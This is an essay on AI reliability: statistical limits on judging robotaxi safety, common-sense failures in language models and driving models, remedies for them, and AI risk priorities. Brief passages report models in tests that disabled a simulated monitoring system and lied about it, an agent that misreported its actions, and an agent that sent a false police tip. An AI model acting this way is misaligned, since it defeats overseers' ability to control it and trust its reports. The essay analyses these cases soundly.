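| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 240 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 380 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 500 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 620 million |

Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by two deaths and got a death rate above the national average. He agrees that there are too few miles for a firm conclusion. Two deaths over that distance are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, and the human rate is well inside that range. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts that death against the miles of both cars, whereas Raifman's calculation counts it against Waymo's miles alone.

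Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and that showing it is 20% better than human drivers would take about 11 billion. These often-quoted figures apply to small improvements. If Waymo's cars cause deaths at a fifth of the human rate, 580 million miles would give the company a nearly 90% chance of showing that they are better. Waymo could reach that mileage around the end of 2027 at its present pace. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take 2 billion miles, which Waymo would not reach until 2034 unless its fleet grows.

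### Cars that share software

All of these calculations assume that events are independent and that the underlying rate stays the same. Neither holds for a fleet.

When seven cars drive into the same kind of construction zone on one day, they are repeating the same mistake. If a fleet's incidents always came in groups of seven, 70 incidents would carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and the margin of error would be about 2.6 times (the square root of seven) as wide as it would be for 70 independent incidents. Serious crashes involving one Waymo car at a time are probably close to independent, but failures to understand a situation are not, because the cars share their software.

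The worst case is a fault that many cars act on before anyone can stop them, and the right count for that risk is software updates, not miles. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in fifty contained a fault that killed 100 people. Even with that average of two deaths per update, a company would have a 55% chance of getting through 30 updates without a death. Applied to updates, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3/30, so 30 clean updates can't rule out that one in ten is dangerous. Driving another hundred million miles on the same software wouldn't lower that limit.

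Software updates also make a fleet's earlier miles weaker evidence of its safety. The school-bus fault came with a new release, and miles driven before it did not show how the cars would treat buses afterwards. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. That goes a bit far, since most of the software and all of the sensors carry over from one release to the next, and Waymo tests each release before using it.

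If a release runs for six weeks, the fleet will drive about 24 million miles on it. Human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 16. That gap is large enough for a company to check injury crashes release by release. It can't do the same for deaths, because six weeks without one only shows that the rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

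Waymo instead publishes a running total for all its software, arguing that smaller portions of the data have less statistical power. The total changes slowly. It showed 92% fewer serious crashes in Waymo's update at 170 million miles, and 94% fewer after 220 million, according to Quartz (2026). If the cars had injured people as often as human drivers do over the latest 24 million miles, the overall reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to about 75%, and most readers would still have seen that as a good result.

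### Incidents without a denominator

Crash figures leave out most of the behaviour in the recalls, so journalists have looked for it elsewhere. In June, CNN (2026) broadcast an investigation of some 1,200 incidents, based on police reports, calls for service and city council meetings. In Austin, a car appeared to cross double yellow lines and drive on the wrong side of the road. In Phoenix, one drove onto light rail tracks with a passenger, who got out unhurt. Cars repeatedly blocked ambulances and fire engines or failed to stop for them, and emergency crews sometimes had to move the cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, said her city's responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".

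Records like these are useful for identifying what kinds of things go wrong. Some failures appear nowhere else, because state and federal rules don't require Waymo to report near misses in full. An Arizona bill would have required this, but it failed (SFist, 2026).

But the records can't show how often such incidents happen. Waymo told CNN that it completes more than half a million rides a week. If the 1,200 incidents had all happened in one year, that would be about one for every 22,000 rides. The real rate could be much higher, since most people who see a car do something odd don't call the police. There is also no comparable figure for human drivers, and blocking a fire engine usually makes the news only when the car is driverless.

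Incident counts also grow with the fleet. Austin's public dashboard listed 172 incidents between July 2024 and early March 2026, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's expansion to 15 American cities. If a fleet drives four times as far and has three times as many incidents, its cars have become more reliable, even though people watching the news may see more incidents and think the opposite.

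Waymo has released impressive clips of its cars dodging people who ran or cycled into their path. As evidence, they have the same weakness as the failures people share on social media, because Waymo chose which clips to release.

### Rates of behaviour

A better measure divides the number of mistakes of each kind by the number of chances to make them. For school buses, that means calculating illegal passes per stopped bus encountered, both for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same streets. Neither rate is public, but Austin's numbers allow a rough comparison.

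Waymo's cars made 24 illegal passes there in about half a school year, and human drivers would make about 3,500 in the same period. Waymo's cars would pass illegally at the same rate as human drivers if they made up 0.7% (24/3,500) of the traffic that meets stopped buses.

Their share was almost certainly smaller. Americans drive roughly 10,000 miles a year each, so a city of a million people drives about five billion miles in six months. Waymo's cars had driven only 21 million miles in Austin in total by June 2026. Even if they had driven all of those miles in that half-year, they would have made up about 0.4% of the traffic. So at that time, Waymo's cars were probably passing stopped buses more often per mile than human drivers, and perhaps several times more often. The estimate could be off if the cars spent more time near school buses than other traffic did. It also covers only the period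 before March, and Waymo reports no citations since then.

This result is compatible with Waymo's crash figures, but it makes those figures harder to use as a reply to a school district asking about buses.

Other people's caution can also hide a problem. Education Week (2026) reported that one district had told its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop. If that prevents crashes, Waymo's crash rate will make its cars look safer than they are.

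Obstruction of emergency crews needs its own measure, such as minutes of delay per emergency vehicle encountered. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and drive the car away. The ambulance found another route, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the encounter did not significantly hinder the response. Even a fatal delay would not have appeared in crash figures, because the car didn't hit anyone.

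Near misses are more common than crashes, so they could reveal a faulty software release sooner. The cars already record how close they come to other people and how hard they brake. But it is difficult to define a near miss in a way that also works for human drivers, whom researchers would have to track with roadside cameras or sensors in their cars.

Rare situations call for staged or simulated tests, and Kalra and Paddock reached the same conclusion about deaths. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. Waymo says the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good test of whether the software avoids human mistakes, but crashes caused by people won't include a car that stops for a school bus, then sets off again because its software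 determines that it is in the way. Test scenarios for such failures have to come from other sources, such as the recalls.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the collision happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. It was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

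In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo argues that a person would have done worse. The company says its car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Using its peer-reviewed model, it estimates that a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

That is believable, but the model compares only reactions after the child appears, presumably with the human driver also doing 17 mph. It leaves out anything a driver might have done beforehand.

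With a little more caution, Waymo's car might have avoided the child, since driving one mile per hour slower might have been enough. The distance a car needs to slow from speed *v* to speed *u* is proportional to *v*² − *u*². Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, which gives 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car going √253, or about 16 mph.

A human driver needs more room to stop because humans react more slowly. The driver in Waymo's model would have stopped in time from about 13 mph, assuming hard braking and a reaction time of up to a second. So a parent who saw the crossing guard and the double-parked cars, and slowed to 13 mph in case a child ran out, would probably have done better than the Waymo. But many parents would not have slowed down, and Waymo may well be right about the typical driver.

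NHTSA is asking the more useful question of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at that hour. It is also looking at speed limits and the car's behavior after the impact. The investigation was still open in June, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. If the software had registered the children and the crossing guard but didn't treat them as a reason to expect another child behind the SUV, this was a common-sense failure, however quickly the car braked. But the car may have slowed to 17 mph because it did expect another child. One collision can't show what the cars usually do, but speed cameras outside a few schools at drop-off time could provide enough data within weeks to compare their speeds with those of other vehicles.

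## Reducing the failures and checking that a remedy works

Some remedies make a system more likely to use information it already has, and others limit the damage when it doesn't. Few have strong evidence behind them. Several do well in one test but fail or cause new mistakes in another.

### More time to think

Extended thinking is the easiest remedy to try because a user or company only has to switch it on. The model may then write down an unstated condition before it answers, but answers take longer and cost more.

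The overall gains on BrainBench were only about 3 points, small enough to be luck. The largest improvement Tang found was on questions about what somebody means or wants, where Claude Opus 4.6 gained 33 points and GPT-5.4 gained 27. That is probably only five more right answers out of 15 for Claude and four for GPT-5.4, but it is more convincing than most of the category results because both models improved. GPT-5.4 also lost 27 points on everyday physics questions, though that is probably only four answers.

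An easier version is to tell the model to think step by step. Li and colleagues tried this with four models on their everyday choices, and it made almost no difference. At least one of the four, DeepSeek R1, writes out its reasoning anyway, so the instruction could add little.

### Prompts that ask for hidden conditions

A prompt can also tell the model what to think about. Jo borrowed a formula from job-interview coaching that has the model state the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the car wash question from 0% to 85%. The improvement seems to have come from the task line, which was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

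The typical response time rose from 4.6 to 7.9 seconds. But telling the model it was an expert adviser slowed it almost as much and never produced a right answer, so a longer answer doesn't help by itself.

With the formula, the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did even better, answering correctly 100 times out of 100. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that when Jo put the formula inside the 60-line prompt of a real interview-coaching product, the same model got 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for pushing the model to answer before it reasons. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there. This explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing only those instructions, and the prompt's length may also have contributed. Whatever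 the cause, a company should test a prompt inside the finished product.

A less obvious danger is that a prompt can make a model cautious about everything, which a test on the car wash question alone would miss. Li and colleagues therefore score each model on pairs of questions:

*S* = P(cautious choice when the condition applies) − P(cautious choice when it doesn't).

A model that always says "drive" gets 0, and one that tells the two cases apart every time gets 1.

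The researchers tested three prompts on four models, for 12 comparisons, and fixed the analysis in advance. The only improvement that held up came from asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps, which raised its score by 0.04. A fourth prompt, which told models to imagine that the most important object or place was missing, cut DeepSeek R1's score from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on questions where the condition applied barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have shown the drop.

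The two results are compatible because Jo used one question that the model always got wrong, while Li and colleagues used 100 questions that most of their models usually got right. But nobody has shown that a prompt can add more than a few points to a model's score for telling when a hidden condition applies.

### Asking the user

Sometimes the information really is missing. The car might already be at the car wash, and a model could simply ask.

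Li and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how much the reply would help. When the researchers added a clause stating the hidden condition, Llama 4 Scout chose the workable option 16 percentage points more often. Two other models gained 11 or 12 points, and the remaining seven, which missed fewer conditions to begin with, gained at most 7 points. The gains would probably be smaller in a real conversation, because the researchers supplied the right fact, whereas a model would have to realise that it needed the fact before it could ask.

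Asking too often is also a problem. People will soon tire of an assistant that asks where their car is before answering a question about coffee. To check for this, a developer can count how often the user's reply changes the advice; if it almost never does, the model is asking the wrong questions.

### Training on known failures

Developers can also train a model on examples of a failure until the failure stops. Song and colleagues describe several versions of this in their survey. For the reversal curse, researchers train on facts written in both directions. For models that depend on irrelevant details, researchers vary the names, numbers and wording in the training questions. Song and colleagues find that this variation works but takes a lot of computing power and covers only a limited domain, and that biases often come back when the context changes.

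The effect of training can be narrow, as it was for the small model that learned the published Alice puzzle but still failed a new version. Training on a thousand car wash questions may likewise improve a model's answers to car wash questions and little else. Adding facts about the size, weight and softness of objects should help a model that lacks those facts, but it is less promising for one that already has them and doesn't use them.

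### Checks before an irreversible action

The remedies so far try to improve the model's decisions. Some decisions will still be bad, and a check can stop the worst ones from taking effect. Before an agent deletes data, spends money or sends a message, separate software holds the action until a person approves it. Replit's separation of the development database from the live one is stricter, because the agent can't normally reach the live data.

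A second model can give the approval, which is faster and cheaper. Song and colleagues report that inspector models reduce errors in multi-agent systems but don't eliminate them, and that all of them need a lot of engineering for each task. An inspector of the same kind as the agent may also make the same mistake.

The reviewer's workload depends on how many actions need approval. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them irreversible, and a person needs half a minute to judge each one. Checking only the irreversible actions takes ten minutes, while checking all 1,000 takes more than eight hours. The person will start clicking "approve" without reading long before finishing the full set.

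So the software has to pick out the right 20, which takes everyday knowledge. It can easily recognise a command that deletes a database, but it would have had little to distinguish the form on which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the police from any other web form. It's safer to hold every action that reaches somebody outside the company, even though most will be harmless.

### Changing a car's priorities, roads or helpers

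Car companies have similar choices. The quickest is often to reorder the planner's priorities, as Waymo did when it put staying stopped for a school bus above getting out of the way. This addresses the fault directly if planning caused it, but doesn't help a car that hasn't recognised the bus. A new ranking can also cause trouble elsewhere. For example, a car that puts avoiding water above everything else will brake hard for puddles even when there is a lorry behind it.

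Some limits shouldn't depend on a ranking. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate system that checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail. This is the driving version of a check before an irreversible action. But Waymo had already described such a layer in December 2025, and its cars still drove into floodwater in April and into closed lanes in the autumn. Such a check can stop only what its limits cover, and it may depend on the same mistaken picture of the road as the planner.

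Narrowing the operating domain is more dependable. A car that never uses freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. But this makes the service worse, and it works only if the company can tell in advance where the danger is, which is easy for freeways but hard for floods.

A company could also require a car to call for remote assistance in certain situations, such as when it detects water across the road, however confident the software is. But a rainstorm could then overload the remote staff, as the San Francisco blackout did, so the cars would need a safe way to wait.

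### Driving models that reason in language

A more ambitious remedy is to give the car a model that has learned about the world from text and pictures. Nobody has to write a rule about burning vehicles if the model has already learned what fire does. In an example from Waymo, the lane past a burning car may be physically clear, but the language part of the company's system can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

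Waymo's research model EMMA went further and used a language model, Google's Gemini, to drive. According to *EMMA* (2024), the model writes all its results as plain text, including the planned path, and matched or beat other systems on several tests of planning and object recognition. Understanding AI describes it as a research prototype that wasn't ready for commercial use. Waymo has since concluded that such models are too slow to control a car in real time and have too little spatial awareness on their own, so in its current cars they only provide hints to faster software.

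Nvidia, the chip company, gives language a larger role. Its *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) produces a path in three steps:

1. The model takes in images from two forward-facing cameras and a record of the car's recent motion.
2. It writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, such as steering to the right to avoid construction barriers.
3. A second component starts from random numbers and refines them in a few passes into a plan for about the next six seconds. For each tenth of a second, the plan gives an acceleration and how sharply to turn. The images, the motion and the explanation all feed into it.

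Nvidia labelled 700,000 video clips with a driving decision and its causes, to teach the model to explain its decisions. Human and AI labellers could cite only causes that were visible before the decision, so that the model wouldn't learn to justify braking by something that happened afterwards.

Nvidia compared this model with one trained on the same clips without explanations. In difficult recorded scenes, each model proposed six paths, and the closest was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path with explanations and 0.99 metres without. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, a difference of about five scenarios. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of one scenario, which is well within the margin of error. The distance driven per event that was the car's fault hardly changed.

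The simulated traffic also followed its recorded movements regardless of what the car did. Waymo compares such simulations to stepping into a video replay, and argues that a simulation is realistic only if other road users react. Nvidia also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but doesn't report the mileage.

A short explanation adds little delay. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a path, compared with 29 for the version without explanations. At 40 mph, a car travels about 1.25 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds, far less than it would before a human driver reacted. But in that time the model can generate only about 40 fragments of text, roughly a sentence or two, even on a powerful graphics card. An explanation ten times as long would take 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel 12.5 metres, a long way if a child has just run into the road.

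### Explanations that don't steer

The more serious problem is that an explanation may have little to do with the planned path. Before its final stage of training, Alpamayo-R1 sometimes cited causes that weren't in the scene. In other cases the explanation was fine but the driving didn't match it. In one plan, the car stopped halfway and stayed there, although the explanation said it would continue after stopping.

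Nvidia measured how often the manoeuvre in the text matched the one in the path. At first they matched 62% of the time. When Nvidia rewarded the model for good explanations alone, the explanations improved but agreement fell to 53%. When it also rewarded agreement, the figure rose to 85%. So a company that judges such a model by how sensible it sounds can end up with better explanations that match the path less often.

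Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the explanation affects the path, since both could follow from the same images. A direct test is to change the explanation and see whether the path changes. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave a later version, Alpamayo-1.5, explanations that called for contradictory manoeuvres, but the planned path stayed the same. They tested only one scene, so the result shows that the problem can happen but not how common it is. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a similar result for other driving models. Removing the written reasoning barely changed their planning scores, whereas removing the data on the car's motion and route made them much worse.

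Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models what mattered in a scene. For example, if the light ahead is green, a pedestrian is standing beside the crossing and a car is parked on the right, the light is the reason to proceed, the pedestrian could soon become a reason to stop, and the parked car is irrelevant. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% of such questions correctly, less than the 46% expected from guessing, while the general model it was built from got 71%. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, which may explain part of the gap. Another driving model scored only 2 points lower than its general counterpart, so training a model to drive doesn't have to greatly reduce this ability.

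Across the 13 models, those that gave better answers didn't tend to plan better driving paths (a correlation of −0.1), though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Still, UniDrive-VLA, which had the most accurate paths in scenes as recorded, went from an average error of 0.7 metres in those scenes to 2.9 metres when a question changed something in the scene, such as the colour of a light.

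This evidence is consistent with Nvidia's finding that explanations improved the paths. Learning to write explanations may train a network to detect what matters in a scene, even if it doesn't use the text when it drives. But the evidence does mean that an investigator shouldn't treat the text as a record of why the car acted. The same applies to the claim by Replit's agent that it had panicked.

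### Explicit rules for hidden things

Some everyday facts are general enough to be worth writing down as logic. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) does this for the fact that things still exist when nobody can see them.

In the main example, a car ahead signals a right turn while a cyclist is in front of it and to its right. The car turns and blocks the view of the cyclist, who reappears a moment later. A neural network detects the road users in each video frame, and the program predicts where each of them should be in the next. If the network doesn't detect the cyclist there, the program looks for the best explanation that its rules allow. The cyclist may have gone behind the car, or the network may have missed them. If the car now covers the place where the cyclist should be, the first explanation fits, and the program keeps the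 cyclist in its account of the scene. When a cyclist reappears nearby, the program can treat them as the same person.

A planner with that information could leave room for the cyclist. The same rules might have helped the Cruise car keep track of the woman after the Nissan hit her, and helped the Waymo car keep track of the police officer it lost sight of. An investigator can also read the steps behind the program's conclusions, unlike those behind a neural network's.

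The program has the same limits as Cyc, on a smaller scale. Its rules can't help if the network never detected the cyclist. They cover movement and visibility, but someone would have to write more rules to cover whether floodwater is dangerous or how long an officer's order to stop remains in force. The program also only works out what is happening, and other software does the driving. Suchan and colleagues tested it on standard collections of street video, as they had an earlier version in *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (2019). Those tests measure how well a program follows objects through a video, so they can't show whether a car would crash less often. This approach suits a short list of facts that apply almost everywhere, and persistence is probably the best candidate.

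### Checking a repair for floodwater

Suppose engineers want to stop a robotaxi from driving into floodwater on fast roads. They change the planner so that when it detects water that may be impassable, the car must stop before reaching it and call for remote help. The numbers below are invented.

The team first replays the original incident 50 times in a simulator with the old software, making small changes in speed and traffic. The car should drive into the water in most runs. If it doesn't, the simulator is missing whatever caused the failure, and a good result from the new software won't show that the remedy works. If the car does fail with the old software and then stops in all 50 runs with the new software, the new failure rate in this one scene is probably below 6%, by the 3/*n* rule.

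People outside the development team write new variants of the scene and keep them secret from the developers. For a flooded road, the water might come from a burst main on a dry day or lie just beyond the crest of a hill. It might be dark, or the car in front might drive through and come out the other side. These variants matter more than the original scene, because the developers may have fixed only the cases they could see.

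**Test for new errors.** Each scene gets a twin in which the water is a shallow puddle and the car should carry on. Suppose the team has two candidate repairs:

| Software | Stops for deep water | Stops for shallow water | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Repair A | 99% | 40% | 59 points |
| Repair B | 97% | 3% | 94 points |

A looks better when tested only on deep water. But if cars meet a thousand puddles for every flood, A will make 400 needless stops on fast roads per flood and B will make 30. B isn't ready either, since it still drives into 3% of floods and somebody could drown. The difference treats needless stops and driving into floods as equally bad, so the company should also set a separate limit for each.

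The scoring needs care too. Li and colleagues gave a language model the hidden condition and had it mark answers. In cases where the condition didn't apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. A simulator that gives credit for any stop near water would make the opposite mistake and count A's needless stops as correct. The team should also rerun its tests for school buses, construction zones and everything else it has already fixed.

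The company can release the new software in stages. The software can first run in the background of ordinary trips, making decisions that don't control the car. Next it drives with a specialist on board, then in 100 cars in one city, then in the whole fleet. This will catch needless stops within days because puddles are common. It will reveal little about floods, because 100 cars may not encounter one for months, and they will encounter even fewer if the company sensibly keeps them away from flood-prone roads in the meantime. The company can fill this gap by testing the software on a deliberately flooded track.

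After the release, the company should track the failure rate per encounter by counting how often its cars meet deep water and how often they enter it. The cars can't do all the counting, because a car that mistakes a flood for a wet road won't record an encounter. Local flood reports, rider complaints and human review of sampled video can help identify the encounters the cars miss. If the cars have stopped at all of the first 30 floods, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 floods without a failure. Without such a count, the company couldn't tell whether the repair had worked, as with Waymo's school-bus update.

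### Does patching ever end?

Critics of this approach think that fixing one case at a time can never eliminate these failures. There are too many strange situations, and a fix for one often fails to cover similar ones. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again five months after a recall for the same problem. Fixes can also interfere with each other. The interview-coaching prompt had grown over months through additions that were each reasonable but together undid the one instruction that made the model get the car wash question right.

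Optimists expect the remaining failures to decrease as models become more capable and fleets gain experience. GPT-5.4 did far better on BrainBench than the older GPT-4o, and Jo's prompt worked better on a newer Claude model. For self-driving cars, Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on single networks that they say can reason like people.

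Waymo is somewhere in between. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that such networks can't meet its safety standard on their own at the scale it operates. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also suit Waymo, which has the longest head start. Waymo still relies heavily on learning from its fleet. A program called the Critic flags poor driving, and the company generates better alternatives, trains on them, and tests the result in a simulator before release, so one car's mistake can lead to improvements in all the others.

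The Critic in that loop may miss the driver's mistakes because both come from the same underlying model, as does the simulator. Waymo described this shared origin the year before it argued that, without a good Critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework". If the shared model doesn't treat a stopped school bus as a reason to keep waiting, the Critic may not flag a car that drives on. Complaints from riders and the public also feed into the process, and they are probably the better protection against shared blind spots.

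A falling failure rate wouldn't settle the dispute. In the earlier example, 10,000 strange situations each occur once in a billion miles. If engineers permanently fix each one the first time it happens, then after a billion miles they will have fixed 63% of them and cut the fleet's failure rate by the same proportion, but the software will be no better at handling anything new.

Testing successive versions on situations that nobody has patched would show which of the two views is right. A regulator or an independent laboratory could write several hundred strange scenes, check that ordinary drivers agree on the right response, keep the scenes secret, and test every major release on them. The tester would retire a scene once the company's cars had encountered something like it. If scores on the remaining scenes stay flat while known failures disappear, the critics are right. If those scores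 rise too, general ability is improving, and the remaining failures should keep decreasing without a patch for every case.

The closest thing to such a test for language models is Li and colleagues' set of 100 choices, which they fixed before asking any model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the human raters, and the much older DeepSeek R1 came second among the ten models. GPT-5.4, which is newer than R1, came ninth. General ability seems to carry over to new questions, but newer models don't always make more sensible choices. No such results are public for cars.

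## How much priority these failures deserve

People who spend their time keeping robotaxis out of floodwater can't spend it on preventing AI-designed weapons or keeping future systems under human control. Researchers disagree about how to divide the effort, mainly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether common-sense failures will go away by themselves.

The broadest official assessment is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots and agents but not software that only drives cars.

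Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Common-sense failures fall under malfunctions, in a section on reliability that covers basic reasoning failures, invented facts and misused tools. The other malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible.

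They did not rank reliability failures against loss of control. They found that AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025, but that no combination of methods made them reliable enough for critical uses. In one study they cited, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. They judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, such as working alone for long periods. That judgement is probably going out of date faster than the finding on reliability, because the length of task an agent could handle had been doubling about every seven months.

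### What researchers worry about most

Surveys come closer to a ranking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds from September to November 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read each other's anonymous reasons and change their answers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by spreading 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years.

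The category closest to common-sense failures is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that don't perform reliably when conditions change. It was not among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The experts estimated that, without extra precautions, dangerous capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and misalignment had about a 17% chance.

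These percentages should be discounted somewhat. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Even with sensible precautions, all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, got at least 5%. The experts work on AI risk and were rating their own specialties. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

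The experts could name any three of the 24 risks as their main concerns, and their choices varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes trusting AI in situations it can't handle, came eighth on this list but twentieth for severity. That matters here because a common-sense failure does the most damage when somebody has trusted the system too much. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which risks extra work would reduce, so their results rank how dangerous the risks are but not how much priority each deserves.

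Estimates of how likely the worst outcome is vary even more. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these results with those from the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean answer to a nearly identical question was 50.5% before the event began. People who attend such events are presumably more worried than most. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), individual estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty, and people also mean different things by "doom".

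### Comparing the risks

A single severity score leaves out most of what matters when deciding where to focus effort. The entries below are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| | Common-sense failures | Misuse | Misalignment | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | Many deaths from one shared fault | Millions of deaths | Large-scale sabotage or theft | Extinction |
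| Likelihood | Certain, mostly minor | Certain for crime, uncertain for mass killing | Certain in mild forms, disputed in severe ones | Disputed |
| Harm so far | Some, including a death | Widespread | Little outside tests | None |
| Visible and reversible? | Usually visible, often reversible | Often hidden | Possibly hidden | Not reversible, or barely |
| Do companies have reason to fix it? | Yes, if customers suffer | Partly | Partly | Weakly |
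| Value of extra research | High for independent tests, low for general ability | High for defences | High for detection | Potentially highest, but hard to measure |

The worst plausible harm from a common-sense failure depends on what the system controls. Bad advice about a car wash could lead to a wasted walk, but a faulty driving update could kill many people before the company stopped the fleet. One expert in the survey thought a catastrophe was possible if fragile AI ran critical infrastructure or defence systems with no fallback, though that would also take serious misjudgement by people. The worst plausible harm from misuse is greater because a person picks the target and keeps trying. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A misaligned agent that stayed within human control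 could still spend months sabotaging or stealing from the company using it. If nobody could stop such a system, the harm would have no obvious limit.

**Likelihood.** Common-sense failures happen every day. So do AI-assisted scams, but nobody has yet used AI to kill on a mass scale, and experts can only guess at the odds that someone will. Mild misalignment is also common, if it includes cases like a shopkeeping agent that puts pleasing customers above profit. Researchers disagree most about whether misalignment will become severe and whether people would then lose control.

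Common-sense failures contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, but most have so far caused delays, lost data or embarrassment. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, though good figures are lacking. Loss of control has not happened, and their most striking examples of misalignment come from laboratories, where some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

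A car in a flood is easier to notice than a bad assumption in the middle of a long spreadsheet, but the AI system isn't hiding either failure. Criminals who misuse AI do hide their activity, and a misaligned system might too, so a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety for those risks. A true loss of control would also, by definition, leave little or no chance to try again.

Waymo can't sell driverless freeway rides until it solves its closed-lane problem, so it has a strong incentive to solve it. Misuse and misalignment can also drive away a developer's customers, but much of the harm falls on other people. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the full cost, while everybody shares the benefit. The share of the harm that falls on others is largest for loss of control, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

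Extra research on everyday reasoning would add little, because developers already spend enormous sums on making models reason better. Independent tests would add more, because companies have less reason to fund tests that might expose flaws in their own models. To counter misuse, outsiders can work on defences that developers won't sell. Misalignment research still has to solve the problem that penalising a model for bad behaviour can teach it to evade monitoring. Research on loss of control could be the most valuable, but nobody can check directly whether it has prevented something that has never happened.

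### The case for low priority

Much of the argument for treating these failures as an ordinary engineering problem comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who proposed the reliability measures for agents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread slowly into dangerous uses because companies must first show that it works in less dangerous ones. They also argue that testing, liability and regulation can deal with accidents along the way, as they have with earlier technologies.

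The history of self-driving cars partly supports them. A company whose cars drive people into floods will soon lose its customers. Uber and General Motors both gave up their self-driving units within three years of a serious accident, while Waymo, with a much better safety record, kept growing.

Market pressure to fix these failures works best when the people harmed are customers. Children getting off a school bus are not Waymo's customers, nor is a patient waiting for an ambulance that a robotaxi is blocking. When Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away at certain hours, Waymo refused. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on the market alone, so this is more a warning about applying their argument than a refutation of it.

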